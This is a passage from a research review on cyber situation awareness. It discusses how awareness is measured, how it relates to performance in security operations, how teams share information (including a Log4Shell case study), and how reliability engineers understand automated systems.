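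*Development and validation of technique to measure cyber situation awareness* (Lif, Granåsen and Sommestad, 2017), presented at a conference on cyber SA, describes a technique made for the field. Evangelopoulou and Johnson designed another. Participants would watch a private network through three monitoring tools while programs attacked it in three ways, and answer questions such as whether there was more traffic than normal. They would later answer the same questions from a log file, without the pressure of a live attack. A large improvement would suggest that speed or stress had hindered them, while a small one would suggest that they did not understand the evidence.

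Two features of this design limit what it can show. The researchers explain the questions beforehand, so participants know what to look for. They also exclude automated detection because, they argue, automation can lower people's awareness while raising their confidence. That is a good reason to study automation, since real analysts depend on it and a test without it measures awareness under conditions few analysts work in.

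Nikolov and colleagues' plan is closer to standard SAGAT. In one scenario, an outside attacker gets in through a phishing email. In the other, an employee copies confidential files and blackmails the company. Software generates ordinary traffic to hide the suspicious activity. Each session has five random freezes, none in the first four minutes, and the questionnaire for the outside attack has 15 to 20 questions. Participants receive a separate score for each level of awareness. They also report their experience at the start and discuss what they missed at the end. The design is sound, though a score of 15 out of 20 would still have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 51 to 91 per cent. Nikolov and colleagues intended to run the study later on a cyber range, a simulated network for training.

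Another obstacle is that SOCs are reluctant to admit outsiders. In a 2025 conference poster, Schuster, Fausett and colleagues proposed to avoid this by developing questions from a simulated attack with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom. They also proposed a way to collect the first evidence on whether the measures work. If other researchers used the same simulation and questions, they could compare results between groups, which is difficult while each team develops its own. The disadvantage is that analysts would have to learn an unfamiliar network, whereas much of their awareness at work comes from knowing their own.

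### A score from the cyber range

*Measuring the Unseen* (2026) describes the Situational Awareness Scoring System (SASS), which automatically calculates trainees' awareness while they work on a cyber range. It has four parts: perception, comprehension, projection and resolution. For each part, it combines weighted measurements of when trainees respond, the order and number of their reasoning steps, which tools they use and how well, how many hints they request, and how their decisions turn out. In exercises with people of different levels of expertise, the scores correlated strongly with experts' evaluations and separated strong from weak participants.

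An instructor can score trainees on timing, tool use and hints during an exercise, without pausing it or writing questions. It is less certain that this score measures awareness. Suppose two trainees both suspect after four minutes that someone is stealing the database. One confirms it with a search that takes a minute to write. The other is new to the search language and needs ten minutes and a hint. They understood the situation equally well at minute four, but the second trainee would get a lower score.

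The lower rating is partly justified, because a person who searches slowly also learns things late. By minute six, the first trainee knew that there was a theft, while the second still only suspected it. Skill with tools therefore affects awareness, and no measure could separate them completely. But SASS also counts skill that made no difference to what the trainee knew. Hints are a particular problem because a trainee who asks for one may have recognised a gap in her picture of the incident, while another who is confidently wrong asks for nothing.

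The fourth part, resolution, falls outside Endsley's definition of awareness. Developers of other cyber-range software have scored trainees' speed and precision from records of their actions, and present the result simply as performance. SASS itself includes decision outcomes, although the description of SASS criticises existing evaluations for concentrating on task completion, accuracy and success.

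The validation also does not establish whether the software measures awareness or skill. Experts who evaluate trainees usually see the same behaviour that the software records, so agreement between the experts and the software suggests that the software could replace an expert observer. It would still be just as hard to tell what a trainee knows. Experienced participants would probably score higher on a test of either awareness or skill, since they tend to have more of both.

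A better test would freeze some of the exercises and ask trainees SAGAT questions. The researchers would first measure how quickly each trainee does routine searches, then compare trainees of similar speed. If those with higher SASS scores also gave more correct answers about the incident, the score would be measuring awareness to some extent. If the relation disappeared, the score would mostly be measuring search skill. The difference matters to an instructor because a trainee with a low score may need practice with the search language or with interpreting the results.

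## Does better awareness lead to better performance?

An analyst can understand an attack and still fail to stop it, so teaching trainees to interpret an incident does not guarantee that they will handle the next one better. Suppose the analyst in the file-server case works out by 2:20 that an intruder is copying the customer database, but needs a manager's approval to disconnect a server. The manager answers the phone at 4:20, seven minutes after the copy is complete. At another company, an analyst mistakes the same traffic for a backup, but an automatic limit on outgoing data stops the transfer after 20 gigabytes. The second company loses far less data, even though its analyst was wrong.

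Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, separates awareness from the decisions and actions that follow it. Some invented numbers illustrate how much these later steps can matter. Suppose analysts understand half of the thefts they see. They decide to disconnect the server in 90 per cent of the thefts they understand and 20 per cent of the others, but have the authority to do it only half the time. Independently of all this, an automatic limit stops 40 per cent of thefts. The chance of stopping a theft is then:

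With awareness: 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67

Without awareness: 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.46

Awareness changes the decision by 70 percentage points but the result by only 21. The correlation between awareness and the result is 0.21, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. This SOC would stop 73 per cent of thefts if its analysts had full authority, compared with 67 per cent if they were aware of every theft. However, the calculation leaves out the harm from disconnecting servers that nobody had attacked, which badly informed analysts would probably do more often.

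### The average correlation

The main general evidence comes from Bakdash and colleagues (2021), who combined 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers. The papers used ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and the plausible range for individual correlations was −0.15 to 0.60.

A correlation of 0.26 means awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Suppose analysts take an average of 60 minutes to contain a certain kind of intrusion, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. For an analyst whose awareness score is one standard deviation above average, the best prediction is about 55 minutes. But about a third of such analysts would take less than 36 minutes or more than 74, so the score is little help in choosing who works the night shift.

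A correlation r can also be converted into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher awareness score performs better. If both scores follow a normal distribution, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation | Variation in performance accounted for | Chance that the more aware person performs better |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 2% | 45% |
| 0.26 | 7% | 58% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 70% |

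The first and last rows matter as much as the average. The range describes how much the relation itself seems to differ between cases, so a SOC can't assume that 0.26 applies to its own work. Awareness may matter a great deal in some tasks, while in others the relation may even be slightly negative, perhaps because people who keep gathering information act too late. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that training or tools that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision.

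The average correlation between situation awareness and performance seems fairly stable. *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, a 2020 draft of the same work, found an average of 0.24 across 492 correlations from 38 papers. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association with task performance as moderate and positive. These results may not differ much, since researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate.

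There are reasons to think that the true relation is stronger than these figures suggest. Unreliable tests lower a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the awareness test × reliability of the performance measure)

Reliability here is the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.43. A correlation can also miss a curved relation, such as the one Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found between awareness and performance in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. Still, an instructor who has only an unreliable test can't predict performance any better just because the true relation is stronger than the observed one.

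### Why Endsley's figures were higher

In her review of SAGAT and SPAM, first published online in 2019, Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. She averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues re-examined 38 of her 46 papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of which her rule excluded. All 241 averaged 0.29, whereas her figures for three kinds of test averaged 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues attribute most of this difference to her method.

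The typical study had 24 participants. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to pass even the looser of Endsley's two thresholds. Her calculation would therefore have excluded a study that found the overall average of 0.26.

Endsley also scored each paper on whether awareness predicted performance, and gave full marks for a single significant correlation. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of finding it significant. A paper that tests three such correlations has a 79 per cent chance (1 − (1 − 0.41)³) of finding at least one significant. According to Bakdash and colleagues, she used the same kind of scoring to calculate how often SAGAT and SPAM detected an expected difference in awareness. Her figures, 85.5 per cent for SAGAT and 64 per cent for SPAM, are therefore probably too high.

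Endsley used the filter because not all awareness is relevant to all performance. For example, knowing which workstations a stolen account has tried won't help an analyst write her report faster. But Endsley used the results to decide which correlations were relevant, so a failed prediction could never count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating before a study which questions should predict which outcomes.

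The average of 0.29 may be too high. In 14 of the papers, researchers tested another 139 relations but did not publish the figures because the results were not significant. Ten of the papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, which makes weak evidence look stronger.

### The evidence from security

Very little of this research took place in security. In *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work* (2011), Malviya, Fink and colleagues compared measures of awareness and workload with scores at a regional US competition in which student teams defend computer networks. They expected awareness to predict performance, and found a "weak correlation" between awareness and score. They presented the work as a proof of concept.

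This fits the general evidence but adds little to it, because a single competition is too small to measure a weak relation. With ten teams, for example, an observed correlation of 0.26 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.76. Students who know networks well would probably do better on both measures, even if awareness made no difference to the score. Fink (2013) returned to the same competition and planned a longer research programme, including game-like methods of measuring awareness under attack.

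*Design and Evaluation of a Cyber Protection Team Planner Work Aid* (2022) describes a test of a tool for planning network defence. Participants planned a fictional mission with their traditional method and with the tool, and answered questions about the mission after each. With the tool, they planned and answered faster and reported less workload. A tool that makes information easier to find would speed up both the planning and the answers, so these results don't show that better awareness made participants plan faster.

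### Is "lost awareness" an explanation?

An incident report might say that an analyst missed a theft because she had lost situation awareness (SA). If the only evidence that she had lost it is that she missed the theft, the report doesn't explain why she missed it. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, warned of this circular reasoning, in which "SA is presented as the cause of itself". He accepted SA as a description of something researchers still have to explain.

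In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued more broadly against researchers treating everyday ideas about the mind as scientific theories. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency to stop checking automation that usually works. They argued that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence could refute these ideas and that people apply them too widely. They proposed studying the characteristics of performance and relying less on inferred states of mind. In a SOC, this might mean recording when an analyst opened a login record and what she did next, without trying to establish what she knew.

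Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experiments supports the concept of SA. They argued that SA is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and that evidence can refute claims about it. Endsley (2015) argued that her critics had misunderstood her model. In her theory, awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. The theory is therefore hard to refute with a single case, because a well-informed analyst who fails may just have been unlucky. Results from many analysts can still count against it if its supporters say in advance how strong a relation they expect.

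The replies can be applied to the simulated theft in which researchers stopped the session at 2:40. The analyst said that the copy would finish at 4:13, but the right answer was 3:22. Suppose that the session continues and she disconnects the server at 3:30, eight minutes too late. Her belief that she had until 4:13 explains the delay, because the researchers recorded it 50 minutes before she acted, whereas saying that she had lost awareness explains nothing. Her belief also suggests a remedy, displaying the finishing time.

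If analysts who gave the right time at 2:40 disconnected the server just as late, the mistaken belief was probably not the cause of the delay. They might all have been waiting for a manager's approval. A stronger test would be to tell a random half of the analysts the correct finishing time at 2:40 and compare when the two halves disconnected the server.

Parasuraman and colleagues are therefore right about studies that measure awareness separately from the outcome. Flach's objection still applies to many incident reports, whose writers have no record of what the analyst believed at the time and already know the outcome. It also applies to some measures, such as the cyber-range score in *Measuring the Unseen*. That score includes the outcomes of trainees' decisions, so any correlation with success would exist partly because the score already counts success.

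The average correlation of 0.26 is evidence that measured awareness differs from performance, since two measures of the same thing should correlate much more strongly. It also means that researchers can't use an awareness score in place of a performance measure. Dekker and Hollnagel's proposal has the opposite weakness, because measuring performance alone can miss gaps in awareness. If Moosmann and colleagues had recorded only decisions, they would not have learned that most analysts dismissed the developers' traffic without knowing what it was.

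### Three gaps in the research

In 2020, Gutzwiller, Dykstra and Payne asked researchers to find out how practitioners understand cyber SA, how to measure it, and whether it makes a meaningful difference to security. They also asked whether tools and methods that improve awareness improve security outcomes.

Researchers have made the most progress on describing the work, through studies such as the goal-directed task analysis in a SOC for critical infrastructure and Schuster and colleagues' interview with a skilled investigator. But these studies cover only a few workplaces.

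Work on measurement has produced more designs than results. Nikolov and colleagues presented a plan for a study in 2024, and *Development of Situation Awareness Measurement for Cybersecurity Professionals* presented another in 2025. The cyber-range score is more developed, but it may measure skill more than awareness. A team with a simulator could write SAGAT questions for its own network now, without waiting for a new instrument.

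Almost no research has tested whether better awareness improves security. The planning-tool experiment measured both awareness and performance, but did not vary awareness on its own. A better study would put many analysts through the same simulated attack, give a random half a fact that the others lack, and compare how much data each half loses. Even a simple test of whether awareness and performance are related would need about 114 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. Reaching that number would require every analyst from nine or ten SOCs the size of the group that Moosmann and colleagues tested.

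## How do teams and organisations share awareness of an incident?

An experimenter can hand an analyst a missing fact before a simulated attack begins. In a real incident, a colleague may have that fact and no idea that anyone needs it. Suppose three people are on duty during the file-server theft, and each knows one thing:

| Person | What they know | Why it seems harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Login analyst | An employee's account logged in to the file server at 1:55 | Some people work late |
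| Network analyst | The server began sending out 50 megabytes a second at 2:00 | A backup looks the same |
| Service desk worker | The employee is on holiday and left his laptop at work | People take holidays |

Together, these facts suggest that somebody has stolen the account and is copying data. The group has all three facts by two o'clock, but none of its members suspects a theft. Telling one colleague may not be enough. If the two analysts talk only to each other, they may conclude that the employee is moving files for urgent work. If the login analyst talks only to the service desk, she learns that the account is probably stolen but not that someone is copying data.

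### Team, shared and distributed awareness

Endsley defines team situation awareness (SA) as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. If the network analyst has to decide whether to disconnect the server, the team's SA is poor until she learns about the holiday. The service desk worker can do his job without knowing the transfer speed.

Shared SA is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what more than one of them needs to know. For example, both analysts need to know whether the account is stolen. They can still agree on the wrong answer. If the account is stolen but both assume that the employee is working late, neither will act.

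In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed distributed SA, which treats awareness as a property of a system of people and tools. Each part of the system holds the information its task requires, and the system works well if information reaches the right part at the right time. Two people can understand the same fact differently because they do different jobs. Distributed SA suits large incidents, in which nobody could follow everything that fifty colleagues know. The drawback is that "awareness" then covers tools as well as people, as "cyber SA" often does. All three facts about the theft were in the system at two o'clock, so a researcher has to study how they moved between people as well as whether they existed.

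### Why teams discuss what everyone already knows

A fact that only one person knows is less likely to come up in a meeting, even if nobody is hiding it. Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that somebody mentions a fact known to n people is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5, the chance that a fact comes up is 88 per cent if all three people know it and 50 per cent if only one does. All three facts about the file-server theft would come up only 13 per cent of the time (0.5³).

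Psychologists call groups' tendency to discuss information that members already share the information pooling bias, and have found it in medical teams, military teams and juries. *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (Rajivan, 2014) tested for it in 30 teams of three people, recruited around a university and trained for the task. Each person received eight descriptions of attacks on an invented network. Four described attacks that at least one teammate also knew about. Two were clues that no teammate had, and they pointed to large-scale attacks that the team could recognise only by combining different members' clues. The other two described isolated events. The participants read for ten minutes, talked for 25 and then reported the large-scale attacks they had found.

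In the first session, when all the teams worked from slides, shared attacks made up 63 per cent of the mentions in their discussions and unique clues 16 per cent. Rajivan and Nancy Cooke's article on the experiment, *Information pooling bias in collaborative security incident correlation* (2018), reports that teams were three times as likely to discuss incidents that most members knew about. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers distributed the descriptions. Half of each person's descriptions were of shared attacks and a quarter were unique clues, so an even discussion would have given 50 and 25 per cent.

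In the second session, ten teams used slides again, ten used a wiki and ten used a display that Rajivan had designed to counter the bias. The display showed each description as a card, drew lines between related cards and greyed out cards that the team had discussed for some time. People could also put cards away.

| Average per team, second session | Slides | Wiki | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
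| Share of mentions about shared attacks | 63% | 67% | 50% |
| Share of mentions about unique clues | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Shared attacks detected | 9.6 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Unique attacks detected | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The maximum score was 18, apparently 12 for shared attacks and six for unique ones. Teams with the new display detected significantly more unique attacks than the others and did not report a higher workload. The wiki did not help, although its users could look up all of their teammates' information.

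Rajivan had drawn the lines between the cards by hand, using his knowledge of the scenario, so the display revealed some of the connections that the teams were supposed to find. A working program would miss some connections and suggest false ones, so the result indicates how much a nearly perfect program might help. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the lines from that of greying out cards or putting them away.

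Bonuses for individual performance may give professional analysts another reason to withhold information. Rajivan describes surveys and interviews in which analysts said their employers gave such bonuses, and suggests that this encourages them to save information for their own later use. If so, a SOC would have to change its incentives as well as its displays to get analysts to share more.

### Giving two people the same view

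In *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity*, Ask, Kullman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a better view of the network helps two people work together. Their participants were 22 Norwegian military cadets training in cyber operations or military IT. Six pairs wore headsets that showed a three-dimensional model of a network in the room, and they could walk among its machines. Five pairs used a paper diagram and Arkime, a program that shows connections as a flat graph. Both groups saw traffic from the same NATO defence exercise.

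One member of each pair first learned the layout of the network and explained it to the other. The pair then looked for the five attacking machines sending the most traffic to the defenders, and for defenders' machines the attackers had taken over. Afterwards, each person answered questions alone but could consult the pair's notes.

| Average per person | 3D headset | Flat view |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct map of the network | 33% | 90% |
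| Attacking machines correctly identified, out of 5 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Affected parts of the network identified, out of 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Confidence about the attacking machines | 54% | 27% |
| Demand of communicating, on an 11-point scale | 7.3 | 8.0 |

The map question favoured the flat group because its four answer choices were maps in the same format as their diagram. The pairs with headsets spent more of their communication checking that they understood each other and less discussing matters such as how many machines they still had to find. They also interrupted or ignored each other less.

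Ask and colleagues analysed the results as if 22 people had worked independently, although partners who shared notes would often give the same answer. The main finding still holds when pairs are counted instead of people. Everyone with a headset found attackers responsible for more traffic than anyone in the flat group did. If the view made no difference, eleven pairs would divide this cleanly in only 2 of 462 possible ways, or 0.4 per cent of the time. The small difference in communication demands barely reached significance with 22 people and might not be significant with eleven pairs.

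The benefit may have come from how the tools presented traffic rather than from the third dimension. The headset showed traffic as the brightness of a line, whereas people using Arkime could also look up exact numbers, which Ask and colleagues suggest may have led them into slower analysis. The better-informed group did not make better decisions. When asked to pick one of four responses, 20 of the 22 cadets chose the same one, starting incident response on selected machines. The study did not compare what the two partners in each pair believed, so it measured individual awareness after teamwork and not shared SA directly.

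### Log4Shell in a Swedish public body

In December 2021, news spread of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the Log4j software that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take control of a server by sending it a line of text for Log4j to record. Many organisations had no list of the systems that contained Log4j, because it often came inside products they had bought.

Andreasson (2026), in *Log4Shell from the inside*, describes how the news reached a large Swedish organisation that provides essential public services. Annika Andreasson, Henrik Artman, Joel Brynielsson and Ulrik Franke published the case study in 2025. They interviewed ten staff, six of whom they found through the first four. They also studied internal emails, timelines staff made after the incident, and the documents used as common operational pictures.

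The organisation has subsidiaries and several administrative departments. Its service department provides IT to parts of the organisation and has its own incident managers. A chief information security officer (CISO) leads a separate security function, which includes a computer emergency response team (CERT).

| Date | What people heard | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 December | An outside colleague told the CERT's technical lead about a possible vulnerability | |
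| Friday 10 December | Trusted outside sources told the CERT that it might be critical | The CERT sent out a warning with instructions for reducing the danger |
| Saturday 11 December | A supplier told the organisation that attackers had exploited the flaw; the media reported that the internet was "on fire" | The CERT began its procedure for unusual events and checked logs; a manager hired a private security firm |
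| Sunday 12 December | | The head of incident management led a task force meeting; the service department began listing servers to check; the CERT began scanning |
| Monday 13 December | The CERT learned that more versions of Log4j were vulnerable | The CERT withdrew its earlier advice and began meeting four times a day |
| From Tuesday 14 December | The CERT manager learned that nobody had exploited the flaw at the supplier | The CISO became less alarmed, and staff began to treat Log4Shell as an ordinary vulnerability |

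The CERT produced a new common operational picture at each of its four daily meetings. Staff adapted these documents and passed them from the CERT manager to the CISO and then to the IT director. The service department kept its own growing list of checked servers, and the incident managers held their own meeting an hour after the CERT's first one. These documents helped the people who used them, but the organisation as a whole had no common operational picture, and Andreasson describes the resulting cyber SA as fragmented.

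The study found three difficulties: the lack of an organisation-wide picture, the effort needed to share information, and errors in some of that information. Stockholm School of Economics' *Cyber situation awareness during an emerging cyberthreat* adds that inaccurate or late information sometimes led to actions that staff could, in hindsight, have handled differently.

The wrong information had different causes, which call for different precautions. The CERT's advice went out of date as more became known about Log4j, so anyone still following Friday's message needed to hear that it no longer applied. The supplier's system did have the flaw, but because of a misunderstanding, staff believed for about three days that somebody had exploited it. Recording who had said this, and whether anyone had seen evidence, might have prompted an earlier check.

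A single picture for the whole organisation would not have corrected the misunderstanding by itself, and could have spread it to more people. Separate groups might at least notice that their accounts disagree if they compare them. The case covers only one organisation and a threat that apparently did it no harm, whereas an active intruder would have tested the divided response much harder.

### What belongs in a common operational picture

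*Information Requirements for National Level Cyber Situational Awareness* (Varga, Brynielsson and Franke, 2018) surveyed Swedish officials and employees of companies that run critical infrastructure about what they would want from a common operational picture. Some wanted it to show the current state of affected systems and forecast when they would work again. A security analyst would probably rank knowledge of the attacker's behaviour near the top of such a list, but according to Ask and colleagues, nobody in research on Swedish decision-makers listed it as important.

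A document therefore has to contain what its readers need, not just what its writers find interesting. *Gamification as a neuroergonomic approach to improving interpersonal situational awareness (2023)* describes how technical staff filter information for decision-makers according to what they think those people need. If they guess wrong, the decision-makers may never see the missing facts. When the CERT's picture passed through the CISO to the IT director, each change could make it clearer to the next reader but could also remove something important.

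In 2025, Salminen reviewed military and civilian research on common operational pictures in *Designing for Cyber Situational Awareness*. 31 papers offered only a concept or a list of requirements, 25 described a working prototype and 22 studied one. Four described a system in use, and none showed that a system in use was effective. Salminen notes that armed forces may keep such results secret.

A second search, limited to cyber security, produced eight papers. All eight covered functions that could support perception and comprehension, and five covered projection. Only the dashboard study by Kaufhold and colleagues also covered ways to help people judge the quality of information, such as links to original sources and signs showing whether someone has verified a report. The Log4Shell case suggests that this gap matters, since a sign showing whether anyone had verified the supplier's claim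 would have been more useful than a better chart.

After the Log4Shell study, Andreasson explored what staff would want from such a system (*Cyber situation awareness and common operational pictures*, 2025). The method was participatory video prototyping, in which future users help to act out and film a design. It can reveal requirements that a survey misses, but it doesn't test whether the finished system improves awareness.

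### The cost of each extra responder

A good picture of an incident takes time to prepare, and the people who know most about the incident are usually the busiest. Laura Maguire, who studies how software engineers respond to outages, describes this problem in a 2019 article for ACM Queue. In her example, a user of an online service asked at 9:22 one morning whether others were getting errors. By 9:23, five engineers were reading logs and dashboards. Within ten minutes, ten responders had tested and rejected several explanations, updated a channel of 4,700 users and asked three other services for help.

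Before a new responder can help, somebody has to work out which skills are missing, find and contact someone who has them, and wait for an answer. The newcomer may need access to tools and then a briefing, usually from someone already working on the fault. These tasks are hardly noticeable in an ordinary week, but during an outage they take attention from the repair, so a team can have expert help available and be unable to use it.

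Suppose a briefing takes four minutes of an engineer's time. If five people join separately, she spends 20 minutes repeating herself. If she instead spends six minutes writing a summary and each newcomer has one minute of questions, the total is 11 minutes. Writing takes less of her time once more than two people join:

4n > 6 + n, so n > 2

The saving disappears if events move so quickly that she has to rewrite the summary for every two arrivals.

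The number of possible conversations also grows faster than the team. Five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45, although most pairs won't need to talk. The blog Surfing Complexity (2026) argues that large organisations end up with isolated groups and duplicate systems because coordinating takes effort. Its post *The coming coordination calamity* (2026) extends the concern to engineers who manage several AI coding agents at once. The separate meetings and lists during Log4Shell may have had a similar cause, since each group could update its own list without consulting the others.

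### Commanders, updates and timelines

Many software companies have borrowed the role of incident commander from the emergency services. The commander assigns tasks and makes decisions so the others don't have to negotiate them. Maguire accepts that this can work when an incident is slow or familiar. In a fast, unfamiliar one, the commander has to follow the technical details closely enough to direct people while also keeping track of everyone's work. A commander who concentrates on one falls behind on the other, and the whole team has to wait.

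During an incident, engineers often move to a private channel where a few of them can diagnose the fault without interruption. Postmortems tend to describe this as a breach of discipline, and some organisations try to prevent it. Maguire argues that organisations should allow it and make sure the main group hears about progress. Her argument is persuasive because interruptions are a real problem, and everyone outside the private channel loses track of the incident if nobody reports back.

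| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | One person settles who does what | The team slows down if she has too much to follow |
| Private channel | A few people can think without interruption | The others don't know what they have found |
| Written status update | One text briefs everyone who joins | Somebody busy has to write it, and it soon goes out of date |
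| Shared timeline | People can see when each fact arrived and who reported it | A newcomer has to search it for the current situation |

Status updates and timelines work best together. An update should list what is broken, what the team believes, what it has ruled out and who is doing what. A timeline records the evidence behind the update. In the Log4Shell case, a timeline could have marked the supplier's Saturday claim as unconfirmed and listed who would check it. Chat logs already record much of this, but Maguire finds them a poor way to brief people, because a newcomer must scroll through everything to find the few messages that still matter.

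Teams can also let people follow an incident before anyone asks for their help. Maguire cites studies of NASA's space shuttle mission control, where staff coming on duty could listen to the controllers' conversations and so needed little briefing. An open voice channel could keep engineers informed in the same way, if listeners stay quiet until they have something to add.

There is little evidence on which combination works best. Maguire draws on observations of incidents and postmortems, and doesn't compare teams that used different remedies. *Human-Human Communication in Cyber Threat Situations* (2021), a review of 17 studies, found that most were exploratory and looked for correlations. Rajivan's wiki results suggest that teams shouldn't rely on shared documents alone, because people can have access to a fact and still not discuss it. At every update, a commander could ask each person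 what they have seen that nobody else has mentioned. In the file-server case, she would also have to think to ask the service desk, whose worker had no reason to join the call.

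## How do reliability engineers work out what an automated service is doing?

A reliability engineer called to an outage may need a fact that only an absent colleague knows, or one contained in a program nobody has looked at for months. Researchers have seldom used the term situation awareness (SA) when studying this work. The few who did studied system administrators, who install and maintain an organisation's computers. Later researchers came mostly from resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how people keep complex systems working, and have examined how engineers explain a surprise.

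### What system administrators knew

Hrebec and Stiber, in *A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness* (2001), hoped to study in detail how administrators picture their systems. Their first interviews persuaded them that too little was known about the job for that, so they surveyed administrators on how much they knew, how they had learned it and what they did when they didn't know something. They posted the survey on 12 internet newsgroups in May 2000 and received 54 replies.

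On average, the administrators rated their mental picture of their own system as 77 per cent complete. They attributed 71 per cent of what they didn't know to software and the rest to hardware. About half of their knowledge came from hands-on experience and 13 per cent from formal education or training. When they faced an unfamiliar problem, they experimented 37 per cent of the time and contacted the manufacturer 16 per cent of the time.

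Like other self-ratings, the 77 per cent figure reflects confidence more than knowledge. Suppose an administrator knows of 100 things that matter in her system and understands 77 of them. If another 100 matter that she doesn't know about, she understands only about 39 per cent of what matters. The respondents were also volunteers, so they may not be typical.

*Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), by Barrett, Maglio and colleagues at IBM, describes visits to large American computer centres, where the researchers recorded nearly 200 hours of video of administrators at work. They took their definition of situation awareness from cockpit research: the ability to answer what an automated system is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. These questions correspond closely to perception, comprehension and projection.

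In one case, two database administrators were rehearsing a change on a test system when a script failed because somebody had accidentally deleted a semicolon. The script had not created a table, but the administrators believed it had created a faulty one and tried to delete it. When the system returned error messages, they thought they had mistyped the delete command, so they looked it up and tried other commands. They saw every message correctly but misinterpreted each one because they were wrong about what the script had done. Getting the system back to its starting point took more than an hour.

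A mistaken belief can also mislead the people who come to help. *Collaboration in System Administration*, a later account of the same research, describes an administrator called George who had misunderstood a network setting. His helpers included an architect, a support technician and a software developer, but only George had access to the system. He misread some of the evidence and passed on his misreadings. A colleague found the mistake after looking at the system himself. A second opinion is therefore worth much less if it relies on the first person's observations.

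### IBM's warning about self-managing systems

IBM was then promoting autonomic computing, in which systems would configure and repair themselves according to policies that administrators set. Barrett and colleagues warned that the out-of-the-loop problem could make such systems harder to administer. Designers can make the problem worse by hiding details that seem irrelevant in normal use. The administrator then has less routine work but more work in an emergency.

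A policy also creates a new kind of misunderstanding. An administrator who mistypes a command can usually find the error by rereading it. If she sets a policy of keeping response times low, the system may follow it by moving work onto machines she was saving for something else. Because the policy contains no typing error, she may not think to look there for the cause.

Barrett and colleagues recommended displays that give an adequate picture of normal operation and let administrators look into any part in as much detail as necessary when something goes wrong. They did not want administrators to watch the automation constantly, since this would cancel much of its benefit. The recommendation suits what they saw in the computer centres, where administrators rarely monitored a console and mostly reacted to failures. Regaining awareness quickly matters more to these administrators than keeping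 it all day. The warning rests on earlier research into automation, because the administrators in the videos were running conventional systems.

### The line of representation

The safety researcher Richard Cook used a diagram to show how engineers observe a service. People are above a horizontal line, each with a different mental model of the service, and the programs, databases and servers are below it. The line, which Cook called the line of representation, consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. Engineers have to infer everything below it from what appears on their screens.

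An accurate chart can still hide a fault. In *Dear researchers* (2026), an open letter, the working reliability engineer Hochstein gives the example of a chart that averages processor use. If 19 copies of a program are running at 40 per cent of capacity and a 20th is at 100 per cent, the chart shows 43 per cent. That looks healthy, but every customer whose request reaches the overloaded copy has to wait.

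The diagram is the framework for the STELLA report of 2017. Its authors, the SNAFUcatchers, were a consortium of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. About 20 people met in New York during a winter storm called Stella, and each company presented an incident it had dealt with. In all three, the engineers' means of seeing or controlling the system were part of the problem:

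| Incident | What happened | Why it was hard to see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Web servers | An automatic update installed a version of the web server software that wouldn't start, and spread it in stages across several hundred machines | The monitoring tools needed the same software, so engineers lost some of them |
| Software testing service | Jobs stopped running because a message server was failing | The control panel showed the message server as healthy, and its supplier gave the same assurance |
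| Slow start-up | A program that processed logs fell behind and held up the main server | Another program recorded every command the engineers typed and had to wait for the logs, so each command hung and added to the backlog |

The slow start-up differs most from a cockpit problem, because the engineers' attempts to investigate made the fault worse. SNAFUcatchers call this kind of circular dependence a strange loop. In the web server incident, the engineers also had to predict how many machines they could lose before the site failed. The site stayed up partly because the update program was already broken on a few machines, so those machines kept the old version.

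Engineers at the meeting often said they hadn't known their system worked that way. The report generalises this as Woods' theorem, which holds that any one person's model of a system quickly loses accuracy as the system grows more complex. Despite its name, nobody has proved it mathematically. The companies chose their own incidents, so the three cases can illustrate how engineers are surprised but not how often.

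### Forming, testing and dropping explanations

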